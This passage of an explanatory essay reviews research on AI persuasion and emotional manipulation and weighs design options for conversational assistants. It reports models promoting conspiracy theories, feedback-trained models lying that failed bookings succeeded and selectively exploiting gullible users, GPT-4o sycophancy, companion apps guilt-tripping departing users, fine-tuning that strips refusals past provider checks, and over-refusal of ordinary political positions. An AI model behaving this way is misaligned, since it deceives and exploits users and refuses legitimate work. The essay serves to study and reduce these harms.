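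Restoring GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards barely helped. The model complied with the request to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points. When Costello and colleagues instructed it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the increase shrank to 4.6 points, but the model still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against a theory. The instruction removed most of the harmful effect and kept nearly all of the useful one, which gives some support to limits on use. However, someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory would leave the instruction out, so it helps only if the developer builds it in.

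The damage was also reversible. After a further conversation corrected the model's false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. Everyone the model misled in the experiments received this correction, but the targets of a real campaign might never see one.

### Facts or feelings

The experiments with debaters suggested that models change opinions mainly by supplying information, and a larger set of experiments supports this. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They told the models to use one of eight strategies. Models that focused on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judgment and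 draws out the other person's experiences, moved opinions less than that simple instruction did.

The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the experiment's conditions. Giving the models extra information about the person, such as their initial views and sometimes their age and politics, added less than half a point on average. Understanding the person may still help, because even without this information every model could read what the person wrote during the conversation.

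Research on conspiracy theories suggests the same thing. Nieman Lab quotes David Rand, one of the researchers, as saying that the debunking chatbot was polite and built a lot of rapport, but "still works just as well" when told to stop doing so and present the facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) analyzed the chatbot's first messages and found that appeals to harms and empathy were associated with slightly smaller reductions in belief.

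Playing on people's feelings may even backfire. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, researchers at Google DeepMind had Gemini 3 Pro try to influence people in Britain, the United States and India on public policy, investments and food supplements. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds. However, the model may have appealed to guilt because the conversation was already going badly. Two other manipulative techniques, disparaging other groups and making people doubt their surroundings, were associated with more change.

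Information can persuade people without being true. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict how much each possible reply would change the user's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made the open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive, but the proportion of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its proportion of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

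The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a Llama model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Users are poorly placed to notice false claims, so they depend on the developer to prevent them. In the later experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how much people felt it had lied or made things up.

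These results weaken the premise that manipulation depends on emotional skill, because a model can evidently deceive people by making many plausible claims, even with little insight into their feelings.

The evidence on what people do is less reassuring than the evidence on what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a model raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. The most effective strategy for getting signatures, which gained 23.7 points, let the model combine all the others, including stirring up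 emotion and getting people to imagine how they would regret not signing.

Emotional skill may therefore matter more for getting people to act, which is what a fraudster or the maker of a companion app wants. But the differences were small, even the worst strategy worked well, and the experiment did not show that emotion was the deciding factor. It also studied conversations of about seven minutes between strangers. Reading a person's feelings is probably far more useful to someone trying to exploit a lonely man who has talked to the same chatbot every evening for months.

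### What models refuse to argue for

Developers can also train a model to turn down harmful requests to persuade. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of this, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, in *It's the Thought that Counts*. Its 600 topics range from whether cake is better than pie to whether the user should abduct people. One model is told to persuade a second, which plays a sceptical user, and a third judges whether the first one tried. The test measures willingness rather than success, partly because it would be unethical to try to recruit real people to terrorism. On a sample of messages, the judge agreed with human raters 84% of the time.

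GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of 100 plainly harmful topics, but it refused every time the researchers asked it directly for help with the same acts. OpenAI had apparently trained it to recognise requests for help with a crime, but that training did not carry over to persuading someone else to commit one.

Later models from some companies did much better. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade on fewer than 10% of the plainly harmful topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried on about 90%, including topics such as torture and child sexual abuse. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these figures describe the companies' training in late 2025, not their current products.

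A difference in skill doesn't easily explain a gap this large. All three models were among the most capable of their time, and a model that can argue for a vaccine or a charity has most of the skill it needs to argue for something worse. Better evidence comes from Gemini 3 Pro, whose rate fell from about 90% to about 25% when Kowal and colleagues set it to reason at greater length before answering. The extra reasoning is unlikely to have made it less able to persuade, so its willingness must have changed.

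OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also shows, in conversations with real people, that training can change which causes a model will argue for without making it a poor persuader. In the last of Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, the researchers told four models to promote a theory and gave them permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 88% to 97% of conversations, while GPT-5.2 did so in 21%. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by an average of 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

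Refusals on the worst topics are weak evidence of refusals on other topics, though. In March 2026, Inspect Evals' *APE*, a public version of the test, reported new results for three models from 2025. The table shows the percentage of topics on which each model tried to persuade in its first reply.

| Model | Plainly harmful | Conspiracy theories | Undermining human control of AI | Controversial opinions |
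|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 79 | 93 | 96 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 13 | 20 | 61 |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 seem to have learned to avoid little beyond a short list of atrocities. The newer GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were only somewhat stricter, refusing 15% to 20% of the requests about conspiracy theories and undermining human control. OpenAI's o4-mini shows that a developer can make a model refuse a much wider range of requests. But it also declined to argue for more than a third of the controversial opinions, which include ordinary political positions that a campaigner might reasonably want help defending.

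A company's new model can lack this kind of restraint even if its previous model had it. After Kowal, Timm and colleagues reported the results of *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025) to Google, the rate at which the latest version of Gemini 2.5 argued for extreme acts fell by more than 50 percentage points. Google then released Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for such acts more often than almost any other model the team had tested.

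Customers can also remove a model's training to refuse. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's customer fine-tuning service, using a method that gets past the company's checks on training data. GPT-4o refused between 9% and 39% of requests before the fine-tuning, depending on the type of harm, and at most 2% afterwards. A company that keeps a model's weights private can still lose control of the model's behaviour if it lets customers retrain it.

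### Requests that look harmless

The Attempt to Persuade Eval states the harmful aim openly in its instructions, which makes refusing comparatively easy. Most people who want to use a model to manipulate others don't need to state their aim so openly. The Google DeepMind researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal with one of two kinds of instructions. The first told it to use specific manipulative techniques, while the second named no techniques and told it not to deceive anyone. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique under the first kind of instruction and 8.8% under the second.

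A rule against asking for manipulation would thus have prevented many of the guilt trips and scare stories, but not all of them. It might also have made little difference to the result, since *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports that the two versions often changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally. Some of that change was probably fair persuasion, which no one should want to block. A filter that looks only at instructions cannot separate fair persuasion from manipulation, because "encourage the customer to choose the riskier fund" could lead to either.

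Checking the truth of each reply would not be enough either, because a chatbot can mislead people with true statements, which is called paltering. GPT-4o sometimes agreed to promote a conspiracy theory even when instructed to be truthful. In those conversations, it kept 64% of its effect without the instruction, largely by paltering. For example, a chatbot might accurately say that governments have run secret experiments on their own citizens, and leave the user to draw a conclusion about the trails behind aeroplanes.

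A fraudster can get around limits on use by splitting a scheme into requests that each look innocent. In one conversation, he might ask what widowers miss most about being married. In another he might ask for an affectionate good-morning message, and in a third for a tactful way to ask a friend for a loan. Honest people ask for all of these things, so a model that refused them would also turn away a daughter who wants to understand her father's grief. The requests do harm in combination, and the model can't connect them if each comes from a different account.

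A provider could look for suspicious patterns across conversations, but rare offences are difficult to detect without accusing many innocent people. Suppose that one in every thousand people who ask for help with an affectionate message is a fraudster, and that a detector catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, it would flag 90 fraudsters and 1,998 others, so about 96% of those flagged would be innocent. Cutting them all off would stop most of the fraud but also deny help to about two thousand innocent people. Asking flagged users for proof of identity, or having a person review their conversations, would be gentler but would cost money and intrude on users' privacy.

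Limits on use face a version of the inseparability problem. Helpful and harmful requests for emotional skill often look alike, so a strict limit on the harmful ones also blocks some of the helpful ones. The overlap is much smaller for extreme requests, since almost nobody has a good reason to ask for a speech in favour of human trafficking.

### When the operator is the manipulator

Refusals and filters depend on somebody between the model and the user wanting to prevent manipulation. Often somebody does. For example, if a company that licenses a model uses it to exploit lonely customers, the developer can cancel the licence. But if a company develops its own model and earns more when people stay longer, no outside developer can withdraw its access.

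*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* tested a farewell in which a companion app's chatbot role-plays grabbing the departing user by the arm and says "No, you're not going." No user asked for such a line, so a filter on users' requests would have found nothing to block. A filter on the chatbot's replies would block such lines only if the company chose to block them.

Limits on use also give power to whoever sets them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a political dispute rely on the same few models, the developers could influence the outcome by deciding which positions those models will argue for. A developer that refuses to help with fraud uses this power well, but the same controls would let it refuse to help a campaign for stricter regulation of AI.

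A manipulator also doesn't necessarily depend on a large developer. When Hackenburg and colleagues had an open-weight Llama model with eight billion parameters choose its most persuasive replies, its effect on opinions rose from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was far larger and more expensive to run. A fraudster banned by every major company could still download such a model and run it.

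### What the law forbids

Laws can apply to operators whom no supplier controls. A law can regulate the skill of reading feelings, the technique used to influence someone, the purpose behind it, or the resulting harm, and the cases it misses depend on which of these it regulates.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* notes that the ban applies only where they "cause or are likely to cause... significant harm". The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome.

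The harm requirement exempts much ordinary influence, such as an advertisement that flatters its readers. It also makes the rule hard to apply to a companion app. A pleading farewell may well exploit a vulnerability, but one more hour of chat is not a significant harm. A year of such evenings might be, if a man loses sleep and stops seeing his friends. Someone would then have to show that the app caused this, even though he was lonely before he installed it. The DeepMind researchers chose to measure smaller harms partly because a slight harm to each person can add up to a large one across a society, and a test applied to one victim at a time can miss that.

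As adopted in 2024, the AI Act comes closest to regulating the skill itself in its ban on inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer may not use software to judge from workers' faces whether they are bored, even if the employer means well. But the Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, such as faces and voices, so the ban probably doesn't cover a chatbot that infers loneliness from what a person types at home, even if the chatbot uses the inference against that person.

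California took a different approach with a law on companion chatbots. As signed in October 2025, it requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was a person. Operators must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be children to take a break. The law requires disclosure and guards against particular harms without restricting the chatbot's emotional skill. It would give some help to a teenager in crisis, but much less to an adult who knows his companion is a program and stays up because it asked him to.

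## What follows for the design of conversational assistants

Nobody has shown how to remove an assistant's capacity to exploit people's feelings, but developers still have to decide how it should respond to them. Several options don't require removing that capacity. Developers could make the assistant deliberately plain, allow warmth only where the task calls for it, or offer no chatbot for emotional matters. They could also let it use all its emotional skill and either train it to have good values or add outside checks, such as warnings to the user.

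| Design | What the developer changes | Level of separation it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant, or none | How the assistant talks, or whether people can use it for support | Manner, or use |
| Warmth matched to the task | When the assistant sounds warm | Manner, plus a disposition to stay truthful |
| Full skill with trained values | What the model tends to do with what it infers | Disposition |
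| Full skill with outside checks | What surrounds the model | Use |

Suppose a woman whose husband died five weeks ago writes to an assistant late on a Sunday. She says that everyone at the office is overly careful around her and she can't face going back, and she asks whether she should resign in the morning. Her savings would last about three months. She may find a bearable job unbearable because she is grieving, or she may have realized through grief that she never liked the job.

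A sensible friend would probably ask whether she has to decide by morning, mention bereavement leave and then let her decide for herself. A manipulator could use the same understanding of her. An employer's wellbeing chatbot could use her guilt towards her colleagues to keep her working, and a companion app could tell her that nobody at work understands her as well as it does.

### What the training rewards

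Any of these designs can fail if developers reward the wrong thing. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model to win approval from simulated users. Other models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, then repeated the process with new ones. The model had already been through safety training, and nobody told it to manipulate anyone.

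In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge and rewarded it for encouraging them. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence. In another, users didn't know that a booking tool had failed, and they reacted badly when the chatbot mentioned the error. Again within a few rounds, the model was claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging violence, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. Their descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while advising everyone else properly. The result held even when these users were not described as gullible. Although nobody intended it to, the model had learned to use what it inferred about people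 to choose whom to exploit.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues added safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Discarding conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the lies about bookings, but the model then began talking people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

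Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what this kind of training can do, not how often it does so in real products. But the timing problem also affects real users. The grieving woman might give a thumbs up at midnight to a reply that tells her to resign, and a month later regret resigning, when her rating is already in the training data.

OpenAI had a milder problem of this kind with real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Willison's *Sycophancy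 in GPT-4o* quotes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's pre-release tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published specification for its models had a whole section against sycophancy. That section did not prevent the problem, because training rewarded other behaviour.

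Companion apps have a stronger incentive to keep people talking, because longer sessions make them more money. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. PolyBuzz replied with a manipulative line 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did.

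Flourish shows that a supportive chatbot can let people leave. It was also the only one of the six apps with no paid extras, which suggests that the business model matters, although one app is weak evidence. The overall 37% figure for the other five includes some fairly mild lines. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which many friends would say.

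About a fifth of the manipulative replies appealed to guilt by implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot, but guilt does not seem to be the main reason such replies work. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds after an ordinary goodbye, 42 seconds after the chatbot begged them not to leave because it existed only for them, and 98 seconds after it said it had one more thing to tell them. Their questionnaire answers gave no sign that guilt or enjoyment kept them there. However, they had used the chatbot for only fifteen minutes, and guilt might matter more after months of nightly conversation.

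In a sample of participants who kept writing after saying they wanted to go, three-quarters said so again, and many were being polite. A company that rewards its model for longer conversations would count these polite refusals as successes.

### A plain assistant, or none

A plain assistant would answer the woman's question and say little about her loss. It might tell her to check her notice period, work out how long her savings would last and ask about bereavement leave. She probably wouldn't mistake it for a friend, and it would have little reason to flatter her. In the experiments on warmth, models trained to sound cold mostly kept their accuracy.

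The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who has studied people's relationships with computers for decades, gives an argument for this design. She objects that simulated empathy misleads people even when its makers mean well. A program has never loved or lost anyone, so it has no experience to help it understand a widow. People who grow used to its comfort may also come to expect less of each other.

The objection is convincing against an assistant that tells the woman it knows how she feels, but less so against one that tells her five weeks is very little time, which is true whoever writes it. Turkle could answer that the sentence comforts the woman only because she half imagines somebody means it. That may be right, but people also find comfort in novels and prayer books written without any knowledge of them. A developer can at least make sure the assistant never claims to share her grief.

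A cold assistant can also harm people who need support. The woman may have nobody else to talk to at that hour, and a list of notice periods could make her feel foolish for writing. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* cites earlier research in which talking to an AI companion made people less lonely, largely because they felt heard. That benefit would be hard to preserve in an assistant that never acknowledged what people told it.

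Anthropic sees a further risk in training a model to keep its distance. In *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses to train its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) discuss a rule of always recommending professional help when someone raises an emotional topic. They worry that a model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the person would learn that protecting itself matters more than meeting people's needs. This is a conjecture, not an experimental result, but it is a reason not to assume that cautious replies are safe.

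Plainness also does little to prevent manipulation. An employer's chatbot could flatly list every financial risk of resigning and leave out bereavement leave.

People bring their troubles to general assistants, so a company can't avoid these failures just by not offering a chatbot for emotional support. OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o episode that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A company can't easily stop a widow from mentioning her husband when she asks a general assistant about her contract.

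### Warmth where the task calls for it

An assistant that matches its tone to the task could be gentle about the woman's husband and businesslike about her notice period. In the training experiments, matching tone to the task preserved more honesty than making every reply warm. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios (*The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality*, 2025) that warmth and sycophancy "come from different behaviors in the model" and that the company can train and test them independently. That fits the experimental evidence, but it is a company's description of its own product.

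Most users may not need extra warmth. *CompanionBench* (2026) tested 28 models on emotional companionship in Chinese and English and found that they failed mainly by offering warmth in place of substance. Models built for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom. The woman may likewise get more from a good question about what makes the office unbearable than from a third expression of sympathy.

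A developer could apply this design within a single reply by separating supportive content, which responds to what a person feels, from suggestions, which move the person towards a choice. There would be no limit on warmth in the supportive content, but the assistant would have to give reasons for any suggestion and mention what counts against it.

Emotional support and advice are easy to confuse. Suppose a woman asks an assistant about resigning from her job. "It makes sense that you dread Monday" supports her without telling her what to do. "You deserve to put yourself first" sounds just as supportive, but it advises her to resign without giving a reason. A second model could mark advice phrased as support before the reply is sent. The developer could then remove the sympathy from a sample of replies and check whether the remaining advice still made sense.

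Emotional intelligence will never be fully separable from the capacity to manipulate, because an assistant can win a user's trust with ten minutes of harmless sympathy and then give one-sided advice. Developers therefore also have to check whether the advice is fair, which depends on the model's disposition as well as its tone.

Matching tone to task is also difficult when one message contains two tasks. An assistant that treats the woman's message as a question about employment will seem cold, while one that treats it as a request for comfort may never tell her about bereavement leave. Recognising that she needs both takes the kind of emotional skill that a plain assistant would leave unused.

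### Full skill under trained values

Another approach is to let the model use everything it can infer about the woman and train it to do so for her benefit. Anthropic's constitution is a detailed attempt to describe such values. Askell and colleagues allow Claude to make emotional appeals that are "accurate and relevant", but rule out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

Under this rule, Claude could remind the woman that she had enjoyed her work until the spring, if she had told it so, because that is true and relevant to her decision. It could not falsely claim that her team would fall apart without her. Askell and colleagues also offer a rough test for manipulation. Claude may be manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable telling them how it is trying to influence them, or if it expects that they would be upset to find out. An assistant that brought up the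 woman's colleagues to make her feel too guilty to resign would fail this test.

Under the constitution, Claude may also give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. In the woman's case, it might ask whether her sister could come over tomorrow. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives.

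Companies that build products on Claude can change many of its habits, but they cannot have it exploit users' emotions or create false urgency against users' interests. They can give it a relationship persona for a companion app, as long as it stays honest. If a user sets up a romantic role-play, a character who says it will miss her isn't lying, because both sides know it is a performance. The message could still keep her up when she wants to sleep, so whether it is acceptable would depend on the model's judgment.

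All this concerns Claude's disposition to manipulate rather than its ability. Askell and colleagues accept that it might be appropriate for Claude to help someone compile a report on manipulative tactics, which it could do well only if it understood them. Their short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction, does not include manipulating a user. They acknowledge that training is imperfect and that Claude's behaviour may not match the document.

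OpenAI's equivalent is the *Model Spec*, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. This promise limits how the models may be used as well as describing how they should behave. When OpenAI introduced an earlier version, it described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", so it evidently expects a model to be warm without being manipulative.

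Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a capability to measure. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities that call for extra safeguards. The manipulation threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe, large-scale harm. Talking one widow out of resigning would fall far below it. The framework is therefore a poor guide to everyday emotional support, though it does address misuse that a model's own good behaviour would not prevent.

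### How well the values hold

Written values matter only if models act on them. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do, using its own code of conduct, developed with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners. Under the code, a model should not pass as human, encourage emotional attachment or prolong a conversation at the user's expense. The test covers nine faults, including flattery, claims to have feelings and tricks to keep people talking.

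The researchers searched millions of real messages to ChatGPT for ones that had led to such faults. They kept 322 as written and had models write 647 more based on other real messages. Each message comes with a list of the faults it can cause, making 3,147 checks in all. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies, and judges from OpenAI and Google produced nearly the same ranking.

The results for 26 models show that developers can quickly change a model's disposition. xAI's Grok 3 failed 67.3% of the checks, the most of any model. Its successor Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, failed the fewest, at 13.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, although both score higher than Grok 4.7 on a general index of ability. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed at around 60%. These figures exaggerate how often the faults occur in ordinary use, because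 Huang and colleagues chose messages that older models had already handled badly.

Claude Opus 4.6 failed between 30.8% and 31.6% of the time, regardless of how long it was given to reason. Longer reasoning had made Gemini 3 Pro much less likely to argue for atrocities. Perhaps a model that reasons for longer readily identifies a request to promote terrorism as harmful, but does not identify any harm in telling a lonely user that it understands her. If so, developers have to train for the subtler cases directly.

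Some faults persisted even in the best models. In 53.1% of checks where a message suggested that the user was treating the assistant as a real person, Grok 4.7 failed to make clear that it was an AI. Claude Opus 5.5 showed this fault more often than Opus 4.7, by 16.3 percentage points, though its overall fault rate hardly changed. A developer who tracks only the overall rate would miss such a change.

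Faults also accumulate over a conversation. Huang and colleagues kept 229 longer conversations secret so that developers could not train on them. Grok 4.7 committed at least one of the listed faults in 39% of these, compared with 32% of the single messages. Part of the increase comes from having more replies to judge. The best models ranked in the same order on the secret conversations, so their progress did not come only from having seen the published questions.

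A low failure rate on the benchmark is good evidence that a model respects the code, but it doesn't show that the model is good at comforting people like the widow. One of the benchmark's nine faults is "positioning itself as having comforting capacity" when a user is in distress, so an assistant that told her only about notice periods could get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues also point out that a failed check marks behaviour that earlier research links to risk, not proven harm.

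In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) gave four models 368 prompts based on how people talk to AI companions, and counted replies that encouraged companionship and replies that maintained boundaries. All four models encouraged companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. Kaffee and colleagues consider both emotional support and suitable boundaries important to users' wellbeing. A developer who reports only one of them could be improving it at the expense of the other.

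### Full skill with outside checks

Outside checks are meant for cases where the model's values fail or its operator never wanted it to have good values. Suppose the widow is talking to her employer's wellbeing chatbot, which has secret instructions to reduce resignations. An outside check could put a warning beside its message about her struggling colleagues, saying that the chatbot is applying emotional pressure and may be trying to keep her in her job for the company's sake.

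Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface of this kind. They had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging people towards risky financial decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window. The others saw labels on replies that applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. They could also open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the aim it might serve.

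People moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting when they saw no warnings, and 3.3 points when they did, a reduction of 78%. Those who saw warnings also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less, though the warnings had a smaller effect on whether people planned to follow its advice. This is a large benefit, and adding warnings doesn't require changing the model.

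However, before each reply the chatbot recorded which tactic it was going to use, and the interface displayed that record. A real interface would lack this information. The researchers also tried to detect tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with scores of 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier's agreement with them was barely better than chance, at 0.01 to 0.11.

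This is a serious obstacle because a company that secretly wants to manipulate its users won't hand over its chatbot's plans. A phone maker or a charity might want to offer such warnings, but it would see only the text. For now, the design works best with operators who are willing to be open, and their users need it least.

Both groups in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the results can't show how warnings would affect people talking to an honest one. A detector that labelled "I'm so sorry about your husband" as emotional pressure could drive the widow away from a conversation that was helping her. Researchers could test this by adding an honest chatbot with occasional false warnings and measuring whether people still accepted its good advice.

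Users still have to act on even accurate warnings. People who had the interface simply carried on with the conversation in 40.5% of their messages, and they challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. A grieving person late at night may have less energy to argue than a paid volunteer. In the employer's case, forbidding the secret instructions would be better than relying on her to resist them.

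### Matching the design to the operator

The right design depends on who runs the assistant and what they gain from the user's decisions. For a general assistant, the best default seems to be full emotional skill guided by trained values, with warmth matched to the task. Such an assistant can comfort a widow and tell her about bereavement leave, and recent benchmark results suggest that training can reduce its bad habits. A bank's or employer's chatbot should probably be plainer, because the operator has a stake in what the customer or employee decides, and few people need friendship from an employer's software. An operator that still wants a warm chatbot should publish the chatbot's aims and let someone outside the company check the chatbot's instructions.

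Companion apps are the hardest case because they sell warmth and make money from long sessions. They also have more to exploit the longer someone uses them. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot for a month, covering an average of 110 topics each. By the end, 13 were convinced that AI could understand human values. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding to mislead people. Warnings might protect companion app users a little, but the experiment on warnings covered only one short conversation with a stranger.

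The most useful change for any of these products would be to stop rewarding the model for immediate approval or time spent. OpenAI has promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block its release even when users like the model. A developer could go further and ask a sample of users several weeks later whether a conversation had helped. Fewer people would answer, and some would defend whatever they had decided, so the ratings would still be imperfect. But the widow could judge the advice after she had slept, talked to her sister and found out whether she could take leave.
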